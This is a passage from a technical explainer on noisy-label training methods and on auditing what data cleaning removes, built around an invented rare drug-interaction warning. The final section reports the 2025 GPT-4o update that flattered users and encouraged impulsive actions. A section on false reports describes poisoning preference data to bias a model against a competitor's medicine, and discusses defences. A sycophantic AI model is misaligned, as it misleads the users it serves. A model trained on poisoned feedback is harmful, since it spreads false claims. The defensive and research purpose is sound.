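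| Methotrexate warning, not selected recently | 2.13 | 1.69 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| The same warning after one trial, loss unchanged | 2.13 | 1.69 | 2 | 0.26 | 1.42 |

If the everyday pair marks the cut-off, the network trains on the warning once and then drops it. To keep the warning in training, its newest loss would have to fall to about 0.6 straight away, because the other four losses in its average are still 2.13. Otherwise, the network doesn't train on the warning again until the sixth pass, when the trial has left the five-pass window. With s = 0.01, the allowance would be only 0.05 and the warning would get no trial.

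Xia and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, the handwritten digits from the co-teaching experiments, and on a similar collection of clothing pictures. They cut five of the ten classes in each to 1% of their usual size, so together these five made up about 1% of the data. They also relabeled 10% to 40% of the examples in some classes as a similar class. The table shows what share of the examples each method selected for training came from the rare classes.

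| Labels moved | Digits, co-teaching | Digits, CNLCU | Clothing, co-teaching | Clothing, CNLCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% | 0.60% | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 20% | 0.07% | 0.37% | 0.04% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.36% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 0.38% | 0.07% | 0.30% |

A method that ignored the class would select about 1%. The rare classes therefore got roughly 30% to 60% of that share under CNLCU, and less than a fifth under co-teaching. Xia and colleagues report that CNLCU beat the other methods' accuracy by nearly 30% on the digits with 10% of labels moved, and by about 5% on the clothing. In a separate test on the full clothing data, with 40% of labels moved, co-teaching reached 68.1% accuracy. Averaging the losses raised this to 72.9%, using the trials alone raised it to 81.0%, and doing both raised it to 83.1%.

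Even the rare digits had about 60 examples each, and training on one "3" lowers the loss on the others. A drug warning that appears only once has no similar examples to lower its loss, and training on thousands of pairs that favour direct answers raises that loss again between the times it is tried. A wrong label can also be mistaken for a rare but correct one, because a large network can memorize it after a few exposures.

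The team also has to supply the noise rate, which sets how many examples the networks keep, and choose s on held-out data. Xia and colleagues used held-out data mislabelled in the same way as the training set. Rare classes that make up 1% of such data hardly affect accuracy on it, so a team tuning this way could easily choose an s too small for the networks to try training on examples from those classes.

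*Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that doesn't need the noise rate. Training alternates between ignoring every example above a loss cut-off and bringing those examples back with reduced weight. One of the paper's formulas for the weight is (1 + L) / (1 + L + L²/2), which gives 0.99 for a loss of 0.13 and 0.58 for a loss of 2.13. The methotrexate warning and the mistaken dog label both have a loss of 2.13, and nothing in the schedule separates them, so both would keep coming back at more than half weight.

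### Cutting the extremes and raising the rest

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) goes further than a trial and gives high-loss examples more weight than all others. A common version minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share α of the data:

CVaR = the lowest value, over all η, of η + (1/α) × average of max(loss − η, 0)

The best η is the loss at the cutoff for that worst share. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group can have an average loss above the CVaR, because the CVaR is the average loss over the share α with the highest losses. Lowering the CVaR therefore limits every group's average loss, and nobody has to identify the groups.

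Mistakes also have high losses, so DRO amplifies them, as JTT amplified planted errors. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this on COMPAS, where DRO's accuracy jumped up and down during training and stayed below that of ordinary training. DRO became stable after they removed the 1,000 worst-fitting of 5,049 records. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got slightly worse and DRO got much worse.

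Their remedy, DORO, cuts off the most extreme losses before applying DRO. For each batch of training examples, it works like this:

1. Sort the examples by loss.
2. Ignore the share ε with the highest losses.
3. Find the best η for the examples that remain.
4. Train on those whose loss is above η.

The ignored examples stay in the dataset, so they can count in a later batch if their losses have fallen. In the invented batch below, α is set so that three of the ten pairs always count, each with a third of the weight.

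| Pair | Loss | DRO | DORO, one pair cut | DORO, two pairs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental click | 2.60 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Methotrexate warning | 2.13 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Careless everyday choice | 1.90 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Correct but difficult code review | 0.90 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary pair | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Five ordinary pairs | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For plain DRO, α is 0.3 and the best η is 0.90. Three losses exceed η, by 1.70, 1.23 and 1.00, and these excesses average 0.393 over the ten pairs. Dividing 0.393 by 0.3 and adding 0.90 gives 2.21, the average of the top three losses.

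Cutting one pair removes the accidental click and gives the warning more than three times its ordinary weight. Cutting two also removes the warning, while the careless choice, also a mistake, still gets a third of the weight. If the batch had contained the more extreme version of the warning, with a loss of 3.00, cutting one pair would have removed it and given both mistakes more weight. A rare correction benefits only while its loss is between the two cut-offs, and it gets no weight if its loss is below the lower one.

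DORO rounds down the number of pairs it cuts from each batch, so a 1% cut removes nothing from a batch of fewer than 100. A team training a language model in small batches could believe it was running DORO when it was running DRO, which amplifies every mistake.

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments, a set of online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not, is the language test, with BERT as the model. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the CVaR versions.

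| Data | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO did best on all three, though on COMPAS the differences are tiny. On CelebA, DRO raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. One result contradicts Zhai and colleagues' statement that DORO improved on DRO's average and worst-group accuracy everywhere. With a second version of DRO, which weights high losses more smoothly, adding DORO's cut on CelebA lowered average accuracy from 83.9% to 82.2% and raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points.

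DORO's two settings, the fraction of examples to cut and α, are hard to choose. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked when DORO cut 0.5% of the examples and declined when it cut more. The theory suggests setting α to the smallest group's share of the data, which was about 0.8%, but the best value was 25%.

DORO doesn't need groups to be marked in the training data, but in these experiments it still depended on validation images with marked groups. Zhai and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on those images to choose both settings and decide when to stop training. They also tried several rules that didn't use the marks and found none satisfactory. The stopping point matters a great deal, because DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied between passes with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

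### What DORO's guarantee covers

Zhai and colleagues prove that, if ε is at least the true share of outliers, the average loss of the worst group is no higher than the larger of these two numbers:

3 × the value that DORO minimizes

3σ × √(ε / (1 − ε)) / α

Here σ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss over the clean data, and α is the smallest group's share of the data. If outliers make up 1% of the data, the second number is about 3σ for a 10% group and about 30σ for a 1% group. But a 1% group can't have an average loss above 10σ, because its losses alone would then push the overall root-mean-square loss above σ. The guarantee therefore adds nothing for that group. By the same arithmetic, it can add something only when the group's share is more than about nine times the share of outliers.

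In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) raise a different objection, that nobody has shown that DORO's batch-by-batch procedure finds the model that minimizes its objective, which is the model the proof concerns. They give a counterexample for the simplest case, where α is 1 and DORO reduces to trimming.

Suppose we want to estimate the centre of a cloud of points, each with 10,000 coordinates. The correct points scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. Small deviations in so many coordinates add up, so nearly every correct point lies about 100 units from zero. An attacker replaces 10% of the points with copies of a single point, also 100 units from zero. The average of all the data then lies 10 units from zero, towards the planted point. The loss is the squared distance from this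 average, which is 8,100 for the planted copies and about 10,100 for the correct points. DORO cuts the 10% of points with the highest losses, so it removes only correct points, and the next estimate moves to about 11 units from zero.

Shared errors can therefore shift the model so far that correct labels look like outliers. This could happen if most annotators make the same mistake about trimethoprim.

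Li and colleagues also propose a method with a proof that covers the algorithm itself. For certain linear models, it comes within an error proportional to √ε of the best result, however many coordinates the data has. Their objective is equivalent to the average loss plus a penalty on large model weights, which protects against small shifts in the inputs but gives a rare group no extra influence. The cleaning step also assumes that the correct data is "stable", meaning that removing any small share of it would not change its average much. That assumption is sensible for estimating an average, but it treats the loss of a small group as harmless.

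### Trimming and raising without group marks

The newest extension of DORO doesn't need group marks in validation. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies the idea to survival models, which predict the time until an event such as a patient's death. The usual loss for these models compares patients with one another, so a program can't just sort the patients by loss. The method instead adjusts two sets of weights in turn. One reduces the influence of suspected outliers, and the other increases the influence of the hardest cases among the rest. The method chooses its settings by the loss on the worst part of the validation data.

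Kim and colleagues simulated 3,000 training patients, of whom 90% followed one pattern, 8% followed another and 2% were outliers. They measured how often a model ranked two patients' risks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. For the worse-off group, a standard model scored about 0.55. The new method scored about 0.70 when it could trim 5% of the data, but its score fluctuated widely when it trimmed nothing.

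The minority survived a cut more than twice as large as the number of outliers, but the simulation made this fairly easy. Each patient had two measurements. The minority differed from the majority in the effect of one, while the outliers reversed the effects of both and doubled their strength, so the outliers probably had the most extreme losses. If the errors had been milder, the minority would have had the most extreme losses instead.

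On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset with added outliers, the linear version of the method scored 0.613 for the worst group, compared with 0.574 for DRO and 0.501 for the standard model. On a second medical dataset the scores were 0.631, 0.626 and 0.618, and the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

### Letting neighbours correct the label

An example's loss depends on the whole model, whereas comparing the example with similar ones, its neighbours, is local. Chen and colleagues used neighbours to decide how far to trust a label. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) uses neighbours to rewrite the label.

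Some methods look for a hidden minority among a model's mistakes, as JTT does, but then retrain only the model's last layer. Wrong labels make this search less reliable. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 100 of them from a minority, and annotators flip 10% of the labels at random. A biased model predicts the true class for every majority example and the wrong class for every minority example. Its predictions then conflict with 1,080 recorded labels, of which 990 are wrong labels in the majority and only 90 are correct labels in the minority.

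Stromberg and colleagues therefore clean the labels first. For each example, the program finds the k other examples whose representations in the model are most similar and replaces the label with the majority label among them. One round is usually enough. If annotators have flipped 30% of the labels and all the neighbours share the example's true class, a vote among 15 neighbours gives the right label 95% of the time, and a vote among five does so 84% of the time. The program then passes the corrected labels to RAD or SELF, two existing methods that search for the minority. Stromberg and colleagues report leading worst-group accuracy over a broad range of random noise levels on four datasets, one of them text.

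Like Chen and colleagues' method, this one handles cases with few similar neighbours badly. If a dataset holds five correct methotrexate warnings, at most four of each warning's 15 neighbours can be other such warnings. Eight neighbours from pairs in which a direct answer won are enough to reverse its label, and the vote can reverse all five in the same round. Neither RAD nor SELF can recover them afterwards, because the reversed labels match the biased model's predictions and no longer appear among its mistakes.

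With seven neighbours, the four allies would win the vote, but small votes are worse at correcting ordinary errors. A bound that Stromberg and colleagues take from earlier work implies that the number of neighbours, k, should grow roughly with the square of p / (1 − 2p), where p is the share of wrong labels, assuming a perfect model would make no errors. Going from 10% to 30% wrong labels multiplies this square by 36, so a rare group has to be larger to win the vote when the data is noisier.

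The method also relies on how the model arranges the examples. Stromberg and colleagues assume that the original model learned from clean labels, though they cite evidence that such representations withstand some noise. They also note that examples of one class tend to form tight clusters, while the groups within a class do not. A blond man whom the model misclassifies as dark-haired may sit among dark-haired men, and the method would then replace his label with theirs. This happens most easily to the examples that the second stage is supposed to find.

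Some of their tests also don't involve rare examples. They retrain on half of each validation set, and in the Waterbirds validation set the type of bird is not linked to the background, so water birds on land are no longer the exception. Preference data needs a further step, because "first answer" and "second answer" mean nothing across different prompts. A program would have to compare examples by how their two answers differ, for example "sends the user to a pharmacist" against "prescribes at once".

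### Learning the weights from a trusted set

Meta-reweighting gives each noisy example a weight and adjusts the weights using a trusted set, which is a small collection of carefully checked examples. The program trains the model on the weighted noisy data, measures the model's performance on the trusted set, and changes the weights to improve that performance. It repeats these steps throughout training.

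The effect of one example follows from a short calculation. Let gᵢ be the gradient of pair i's loss, a list of numbers that describes how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters. Let G be the same list for the trusted set. If pair i has weight wᵢ and the training step has size a, the pair changes the trusted loss by about

−a × wᵢ × (gᵢ · G)

When the pair and the trusted set move the model in the same direction, the product gᵢ · G is positive and the program raises the pair's weight. If the trusted set contains warnings about drug interactions, the product for the methotrexate warning should be positive. If the trusted set covers only unrelated matters, the product is close to zero and gives no reason to keep or drop the warning. If many trusted pairs reward direct answers to everyday questions, the product may be negative. The program would then lower the weight of a correct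 warning even though every label in the trusted set was right.

A trusted set drawn at random is likely to miss rare examples. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains five about methotrexate. A random sample of 200 has a 90% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the team would have to check about 4,500 pairs, nearly half the dataset.

Training may still discard the methotrexate warning even if the trusted set contains it. Meta-Weight-Net, an earlier method for noisy labels, learns a function that sets an example's weight from its loss alone. The dog label and the warning have the same loss, so they get the same weight, whatever the trusted set contains.

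Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what ideal weights would do in DPO. For a given pair of answers, let c be the share of people who would prefer the first answer if nobody made labelling errors, and let r be the share of recorded labels that favour it. Training recovers the clean preference if

weight of labels for the first answer / weight of labels against it = [c / (1 − c)] / [r / (1 − r)]

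Suppose 90% of informed annotators would choose the drug warning, but only 40% of the recorded labels favor it. The odds in favor of the warning are 9 among informed annotators and 0.67 among the recorded labels, so each label for the warning has to count 13.5 times as much as a label against it. The proof that meta-reweighting finds such weights assumes that every example has some chance of entering the trusted set. If a team fills that set with everyday questions, the assumption fails for the cases that need the largest correction.

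Checked preference pairs are expensive, so Qu and colleagues replace the trusted set with a consistency test. A program translates each prompt from English into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. The model then compares the same two answers under both versions of the prompt, and the program adjusts the pairs' weights so that the two preferences agree. The model's current preference serves as a provisional label. A small network sets each pair's weight from the margin between the answers' scores and the sum of those scores.

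Qu and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on HH-RLHF dialogues with randomly flipped labels. They report that it beat several other versions of DPO, most clearly at medium and high noise.

Random flips are a favourable case for the consistency test, because the model learns nothing systematic from them. A model that has learned to prefer direct answers will probably prefer the confident prescription under both wordings of the question, and so pass the test with the dangerous answer as its provisional label. That result doesn't support raising the weight of the warning, and may support lowering it. The weighting network helps little, because the drug and dog pairs have the same margin and it can distinguish them only by the sum of their scores.

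### The outside information each approach needs

| Approach | Information the team has to supply |
|---|---|
| CNLCU | The share of wrong labels, and held-out data with enough rare cases to show whether the trials help |
| DORO | The shares to cut and to raise, with marked groups in validation or another reliable way to choose them |
| Label spreading | A model that places rare cases close together, and enough such cases to win a local vote |
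| Meta-reweighting | Checked examples of the rare case, and weights that depend on more than the loss |
| Consistency instead of a trusted set | A model that already leans towards the right answer on the rare case |

Checked examples are probably the easiest of these to obtain when somebody already knows about the danger. A pharmacist could write 50 trusted pairs about known drug interactions in a few days, whereas a random sample would have to be enormous to contain them. Nobody can write such pairs for a danger that nobody has thought of, so the team has to look for it among the examples that human reviewers pull out of the discarded data.

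## How can a team check what its cleaning removed?

Reviewers can recover a rare correction from the removed data only if the team has kept that data and knows what the cleaning did to each example, so the audit has to start before the cleaning.

### Record every weight

For each example and each pass through the data, the training program should save the loss value, the weight, who or what supplied the label, and whether the method reversed it. A list of deleted examples isn't enough, because some loss functions reduce the influence of surprising pairs without deleting them. For these loss functions, the team can calculate what share of its usual influence on training each pair keeps, average that share over all passes, and, in the later tests, treat any pair averaging below, say, 20% as discarded.

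NASA's satellite data on the Antarctic ozone hole show the value of keeping the original data. NASA's software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, as possible errors, but it kept them. In mid-1984, when the ozone processing team processed the data for October 1983, it noticed a sudden rise in flags. This account comes from a letter by Richard McPeters, the head of the team, which Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The letter corrects the popular story that British scientists found the hole first because NASA's software had thrown out the low readings.

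*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains the delay that followed. The team compared its satellite readings with data from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about twice as much ozone. The station's figures were wrong, and scientists later retracted them. In October 1984, new data from the same station supported the satellite readings. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper came out.

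Joe Farman, who led the British group, was more critical of NASA's role. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment under Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data without anyone being told. The December abstract supports NASA's claim that its team had noticed. In both accounts, the software flagged the readings but did not delete them, which is why NASA could reprocess them.

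A team that cleans feedback also needs to be able to restore what it removed, and someone has to track the number of flags. The South Pole error is a reason not to let a single outside check overrule a surprising signal.

### Compare removal rates

With the log and some tags, the team can calculate what share of examples the method removed from each topic, source and annotator group. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) did this for a filter that keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs that a model called CLIP rates as the best matches. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words.

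The dataset did not record who was in the pictures, so the researchers relied on keywords and face-analysis software. These substitutes can mislead. For example, the keywords "black" and "white" mostly described clothes, so the researchers dropped them.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters used to clean web text for training language models. They found that 13 were more likely to remove text that a classifier had labelled African American Language than text it had labelled White Mainstream English. But when three native speakers checked samples from another web collection, they found features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts that the classifier had labelled with the highest confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the text that the 13 filters removed as African American Language may therefore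 have been worth removing.

Filters don't always remove more from small groups. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) tested a program that ranks medical images by how likely they are to be off-topic, and found no sign that it ranked images from under-represented skin types or demographic groups higher.

Even when a filter removes a far larger share of labels from one group, the removed labels may be wrong. Suppose 150 of the 10,000 labels in the earlier invented example concern drug interactions, including 50 rare corrections and 40 errors. The filter would remove about 77 of the 150, or 51%, compared with 11% of the rest. It would also remove 51% if the topic had no rare corrections and 56% of its labels were wrong, so the team can tell these cases apart only by reviewing the labels.

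In very small groups, high removal rates also occur by chance. If a filter removed 11.6% of labels at random, it would remove at least three of the five labels in a given topic 1.3% of the time. A dataset with 200 topics of that size would probably have two or three where this happened.

### Plant examples with known answers

A team can test whether a filter removes correct labels by adding examples it knows are labeled correctly, running the cleaning again and counting how many remain. For example, a pharmacist might write 50 correctly labeled pairs, each with a warning about a different drug interaction, and 50 pairs about other interactions with the wrong answer marked as chosen. If the filter removes 40 of the correct pairs and 42 of the wrong ones, it is responding to the topic rather than to the errors. The true removal rate for correct warnings like these is then probably between 66%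 and 90%.

The planted pairs should be as isolated as real rare corrections. Fifty warnings about methotrexate would lower one another's losses and survive cleaning more often than a single warning would. Even warnings about 50 different drugs may lower one another's losses a little, so it would be safer to plant a few at a time over several runs. The planted pairs should also match the length and style of ordinary entries, and the team has to remove the deliberately wrong ones before training the final model.

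The team should plant test examples before the first cleaning step. Grossman and Cormack (2021) explain why in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, using the example of lawyers who search a company's files for evidence. These searches often use keywords, then a machine-learning tool, then human reviewers. If these steps find 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole search finds only 42% of them. Preference data may likewise go through a majority vote, a safety judge and a loss filter. A test of the loss filter alone would miss anything the vote and the judge had removed.

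### Review a random sample

Planted examples cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. To find others, people have to read a random sample of the discards. In the 10,000-label example, the filter discarded 1,158 labels, of which 80, or about 7%, were rare corrections. The chance that a sample of n discards contains at least one is

1 − (1 − share of rare corrections)^n

At 7%, 42 reviews give a 95% chance. At 0.5%, in a large pile of discards, the team needs about 600.

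Finding none doesn't prove that there are none. Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, uses the same reasoning for legal searches to calculate the largest share that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n documents without a find:

ln(1 − share) = ln(0.05) / n

If a team reviews 42 discards and finds no rare corrections, such corrections could still make up 7% of everything discarded. After 600 reviews without one, the share could still be 0.5%, or 5,000 rare corrections in a million discards. Lawyers have often used samples of 2,399 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of that size estimates the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile to within two percentage points. That margin is too wide to measure a kind of document that makes up half a percent of the pile. Grossman and Cormack warn that samples of this size can expose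 a major failure but can't guarantee success.

A random sample is also a poor way to find one particular topic. If the 1,158 discards include five warnings about methotrexate, reviewing 42 discards at random has only a 17% chance of finding any of them. The team should therefore take extra samples from topics with unusually high removal rates.

Most of what the reviewers read will be real errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for the share:

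errors among the flagged examples = errors in the data × share of errors flagged / share of all examples flagged

For the 10,000 labels, the share is 78%. The same formula works for rare corrections if the team knows what share of them the filter flags. The team can estimate that share from the planted examples, then combine it with a guess at how common rare corrections are to decide how many discards to review.

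Guo also measured how often models are wrong when they all reject a label. In ImageNet's validation set, 66 classifiers all disagreed with the recorded labels of 1,892 images. People who had relabelled these images judged 61% of the original labels wrong. Most of the correctly labelled images showed several objects, so the models may have named a different one. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), human reviewers confirmed errors in 68% to 90% of the most suspicious samples from three handwriting collections. The rest were valid but hard to read.

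The reviewers should read some of the kept examples too. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found wrong labels on about 10.5% of 400,000 scanned documents, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. They report that model-based detectors miss frequent, systematic errors, presumably because a model learns them as if they were correct. The common preference for confidently prescribing trimethoprim could go unnoticed in the same way. Larson and Leach also had to write criteria for each category because the dataset had none. Reviewers of preference data need written rules too, for example on whether a warning improves an answer when the user didn't ask about risks.

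### Hide the filter's verdict

A reviewer who sees only discarded examples will soon notice that most of them are errors, and may start to reject the valid ones out of habit. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who can guess the earlier verdict to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people who knew the answer. The team can prevent this by mixing in an equal number of kept examples and hiding which are which.

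The team should also add some of the planted pairs to the mix to measure the reviewers' own mistakes. When Guo tested one annotator on images with known answers, the annotator passed 29% of the wrong labels but rejected none of the correct ones. Two AI judges did worse than the annotator on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, finding wrong labels on 4.0% of the images compared with the annotator's 10%.

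The sample is also less useful if reviewers lack the knowledge to recognize rare corrections. If these corrections make up 7% of the discards and general annotators recognize only one in five, the share they can spot falls to 1.4%. They would then need to review 213 discards instead of 42 for a 95% chance of finding one.

### When to ask a second reviewer

At five minutes each, 42 reviews take three and a half hours, and reading all 1,158 discards takes about 97 hours. For a dataset 100 times as large, reading every discard would take almost 10,000 hours, so the team has to decide which ones are worth reading.

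Whether removing the discards helps depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Removal keeps 900 errors out of training but also loses 80 rare corrections and 178 ordinary labels. Even if losing the ordinary labels doesn't matter, removal does net harm once losing a rare correction is more than about 11 times as harmful as keeping an error (900 / 80). If losing an ordinary label is as harmful as keeping an error, the threshold falls to about 9 ((900 − 178) / 80).

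The ratio is a judgement about harm and differs between topics. It is much higher for the only warning about a dangerous prescription than for one of hundreds of similar labels.

The same reasoning works for single examples. Suppose keeping an error has a loss of 1, deleting a rare correction has a loss of 20 and a second review has a loss of 0.3. The expected loss from keeping an example is the probability that its label is wrong, and the expected loss from deleting it is 20 times the probability that it is a rare correction. The numbers below are invented and leave out the small loss from deleting an ordinary label.

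| Flagged pair | Chance of an error | Chance of a rare correction | Cost of keeping | Cost of deleting | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 95% | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.02 | Delete |
| Tone of a reply | 20% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.40 | Keep |
| Drug interaction | 50% | 40% | 0.50 | 8.00 | Review |

The drug pair goes to a second reviewer even though there is about an even chance that its label is wrong. A pair is also worth reviewing if the annotator gave a written explanation, has relevant training, or has been right about similar cases before. Until the reviewer decides, the team can hold the pair out of training without deleting it.

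The reviewer needs to know enough about the subject to judge the removed feedback. The drug warning needs a pharmacist, and the bug that appears when two users save at once needs a programmer who can run both fixes. A member of the small religious community can say whether others there would find the joke about funeral rites demeaning.

Even annotators with relevant expertise can agree on one question and not on another. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers with some training in linguistics judge texts. Their agreement score was 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written a text, but −0.02, no better than chance, on whether it reinforced a stereotype.

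One expert may not be enough even for a factual question. Grossman and Cormack estimate that one legal expert finds about 65% of the documents that a second expert judges relevant. A majority of three experts might find about 75%. So a single "no" is weak grounds for deleting a warning whose loss would be harmful. The extra votes should come from people with the same expertise.

AI models could do some of this work more cheaply. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that lets a model label the items it is confident about. The method keeps the share of wrong labels below a chosen limit on average, but individual runs can exceed it. In one test with a 10% limit and only ten checked examples to set the cut-off, the worst tenth of runs had at least 21% wrong labels. With 1,000 checked examples, that figure fell to 11%. But even if such a method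 labelled all 1,158 discards with exactly 10% wrong, it would make about 116 errors, which is more than the total number of rare corrections.

### Calibrate the error detector

Teams usually use a model to estimate the chance that a label is wrong, but its probabilities may be badly off for rare kinds of example. A model is calibrated if about 70% of its predictions made with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) added a calibration step to four error detectors, including Cleanlab and one that ranks examples by loss. They compared the model's confidence with how often it was right on held-out examples, then adjusted its probabilities before looking for errors.

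Across 19 tabular and text datasets, the uncalibrated detectors removed examples from the smaller classes faster than other examples. The calibrated detectors removed both groups at the same rate, and classifiers trained on the remaining data did better. In one set of text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, the five labels an uncalibrated detector ranked as most suspicious were all "spam", but three were correct. After calibration, its top five included real spam wrongly marked as legitimate.

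A few dozen checked examples were enough to help, and going beyond a few hundred added little. Calibrating on data with as many errors as the training set helped less but did no significant harm.

Calibrating all preference pairs together would not help the methotrexate warning. The model gives both the warning and the dog label a probability of 0.12, so any single adjustment would move them to the same new value. The team would have to calibrate the drug pairs separately. If a pharmacist checked 50 drug labels with probabilities near 0.12 and found 45 of them correct, the adjusted probability would be 0.9, and the detector would not flag the warning. Chibane and colleagues tested linear classifiers with small classes, so we can still only guess whether this works for rare topics in preference data.

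### False reports that look rare

If a team protects rare reports, attackers have a reason to imitate them. Someone who wants a model to warn people against a competitor's medicine could submit a few false reports of a dangerous interaction. These would have a high loss and few similar examples, like a true warning. A rule that kept or amplified every unusual safety report would include them, as JTT included nearly all the planted errors in CelebA.

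Having a pharmacist look up the claim is a better defence than any score, because an attacker can make a false report look real but can't change the reference work. The attacker could still overwhelm the reviewers, since 1,000 false reports would take 83 hours to check at five minutes each. The team could limit how many reports each account can send for review and give priority to annotators whose earlier reports proved right, though a patient attacker might build up a good record first.

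Requiring two independent reports would stop some attackers, but it would also block the one annotator who knows about methotrexate. It is safer to let a single report trigger a review and to train on that report only after somebody has confirmed it.

### Train with and without the filter

The last test takes the most work because the team has to train several models. The team can follow the experiment proposed earlier for the 50 pharmacist-checked warnings. Chibane and colleagues used a similar design and added a model trained after perfect filtering, which removes only the wrong labels, to show how much any filter could gain. An audit should also include a model trained on the filtered data plus the examples that reviewers rescued. If this model does much better on rare cases, the rescued examples were worth the reviewers' time.

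In *Designing Data* (2023), researchers at Apple compared automatic data removal with human review, using classifiers trained on phone-sensor recordings from 33 people as they typed. The automatic method removed the 0.1% of the data that was least familiar to the model. In the other method, people looked through the unfamiliar samples and removed the same number of truly noisy ones. Automatic removal also deleted important outliers. The recordings of an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone, for example, were as unfamiliar to the model as badly distorted data. Later attempts to improve the model worked less well after automatic removal than after human review.

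The team should test rare cases separately and use enough of them to distinguish a real drop in accuracy from chance. With 50 rare questions, a drop from 80% to 60% is only just large enough. Training each version of the model several times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

### When people overrule the warning

A team can also keep a rare signal until the release decision and then overrule it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its scores on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, the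 tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It released the update because of the positive results, began to withdraw it three days later, and afterwards called the decision to release it "the wrong call".

People knew about the testers' concerns and decided that the averages mattered more. In robust reweighting, by contrast, an algorithm gives training examples less weight because they are surprising.

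In the update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That changed the relative weight of whole sources of feedback, whereas robust methods discount individual examples within a source. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it didn't report that any filter had removed correct warnings.

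OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgements, even when the user tests look good. A team that audits its data cleaning could similarly commit, before it sees any results, to rejecting the filter if accuracy on rare cases falls by more than a set amount.
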